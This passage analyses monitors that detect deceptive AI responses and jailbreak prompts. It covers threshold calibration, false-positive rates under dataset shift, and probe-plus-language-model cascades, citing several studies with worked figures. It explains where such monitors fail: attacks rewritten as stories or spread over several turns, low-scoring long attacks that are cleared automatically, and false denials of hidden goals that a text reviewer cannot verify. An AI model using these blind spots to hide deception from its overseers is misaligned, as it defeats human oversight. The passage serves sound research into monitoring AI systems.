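Gao gives the smallest sample of honest examples that can guarantee a limit on the false-positive rate with 95% confidence. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest of m honest scores. The true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m scores fall in the lower 95% of honest scores, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. This probability falls below 5% at 59 examples. A limit of 1% takes 299 examples, and a limit of one in 20,000 takes about 60,000. The examples have to be independent, so ten attempts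 at one task count as one. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit.

Ordinary traffic can easily supply 60,000 responses for setting a monitor's threshold, but about six of them would be deceptive if the rate is one in 10,000. A threshold that flags one in 20,000 would flag only the three highest-scoring responses. If the monitor works well, those three would be deceptive, and the threshold would be too high to catch the other deceptive responses. Someone would have to read the highest-scoring responses and remove the lies before setting the threshold, which is possible only for lies a reader can recognize.

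A threshold set on ordinary chat can also fail on other traffic. Suppose honest chat responses have scores centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If honest coding responses center on 1 instead, with the same spread, the threshold flags 9% of them. If deceptive coding responses also shift upward by 1, the AUROC is the same on coding traffic as on chat, and a researcher who reported only AUROC would miss the increase in false positives.

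Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect on their jailbreak detectors. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. Their linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of prompts in one collection and 15% to 26% in another, depending on the language model. The probe's training data also included harmless Dolly prompts, so the probe may have given such prompts unusually low scores, which would have made the threshold too low.

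The probe's original threshold would have flagged real users' prompts far too often. Resetting it on those prompts brought false positives back to about 5% or below, but the probe's average recall across twelve types of jailbreak fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

A change of dataset can also make a lie detector's honest and deceptive scores overlap more, and moving the threshold can't fix that. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested probes on DolusChat, a set of conversations in which the assistant can disclose or hide sensitive facts. For Qwen models, probes trained on MASK had false-positive rates above 30% at thresholds that gave 90% recall. For models with more than a billion parameters, probes trained on DolusChat had rates below 3% at the same recall. Probes trained on MASK transferred better on Llama models but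 still had more false positives than those trained on DolusChat.

If the 90% refers to recall on DolusChat in both cases, a badly placed threshold can't explain the difference. Assuming bell curves of equal width, a false-positive rate of 3% at 90% recall implies a gap of 3.2 standard deviations, while a rate of 30% implies a gap of 1.8. In a million responses containing 100 lies, the transferred probe would catch 90 lies and raise about 300,000 false alarms.

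### Passing the doubtful cases to a second monitor

A probe can screen all the traffic and leave the harder judgments to a slower monitor, so that many of its false alarms take up computing time instead of a person's time.

Kramár and colleagues describe such a design for detecting requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores every prompt, and two thresholds divide the scores into three bands. The system clears prompts in the lowest band, flags those in the highest, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is an attack.

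The table compares the errors of the probe and Flash when each works alone.

| Error | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
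| Weighted error over all tests | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language models, and its errors often differ from Flash's, so combining them can correct errors. Kramár and colleagues report that the combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

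The cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars on accuracy are wide and mostly overlap. The share of prompts sent to Flash is unclear, since Kramár and colleagues give it as 8% for the most accurate combination but about 3% in an appendix. One-fiftieth of the cost would correspond to roughly 2%, so the cost figure may describe a different pair of thresholds.

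Flash can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because it only receives prompts that score between the two thresholds. The system automatically clears an attack that scores below the lower threshold and flags a harmless prompt that scores above the upper one. A probe that gives long attacks very low scores, as Gemini's averaging probe probably did, would therefore let them through however good Flash is.

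In a simpler design, the second monitor reviews everything the probe flags. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which pairs a scanner for website vulnerabilities with a language model, points out that the combined recall can't exceed the scanner's. The probe's threshold should therefore be loose. The *AgentDecept* probe for false claims is a poor alarm at 1%, but at 5% it caught all 37 deceptive runs, which makes it a promising first filter.

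*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the arithmetic for combining two monitors. If they make independent errors, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the second monitor has 50% recall at 1% false positives. With the *AgentDecept* probe at 5%, again treating its rates as per response, a million responses give these results:

| Stage | Deceptive responses left | Honest responses left | Precision |
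|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the probe | 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| After the second monitor | 50 | 500 | 9% |

The language model reads about 5% of the traffic, and a person can check the 550 remaining alarms in about 18 hours. This is a large improvement on spending more than 330 hours to get 19 catches, even though neither monitor is very accurate.

The improvement depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that monitors from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and that a second monitor adds nothing if it always repeats the first one's errors. Suppose the second monitor repeats one in ten of the probe's false alarms and its errors on the rest are independent of the probe's. About 5,450 false alarms then remain instead of 500, and precision falls from 9% to 0.9%. Role-play and honest denials of knowledge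 could well cause shared mistakes, since both can look deceptive to a probe and to a reader.

A reviewer that sees only text also can't check every kind of lie. In *AgentDecept*, the lies contradict the record of what the agent did, so a language model with the full record can check them. But if the probe correctly flags a false denial of a hidden goal, the text may contain no evidence of the lie, and the reviewer may dismiss the alarm. Kramár and colleagues tested for harmful requests, which a language model can often recognize from the prompt, so their results don't cover this problem.
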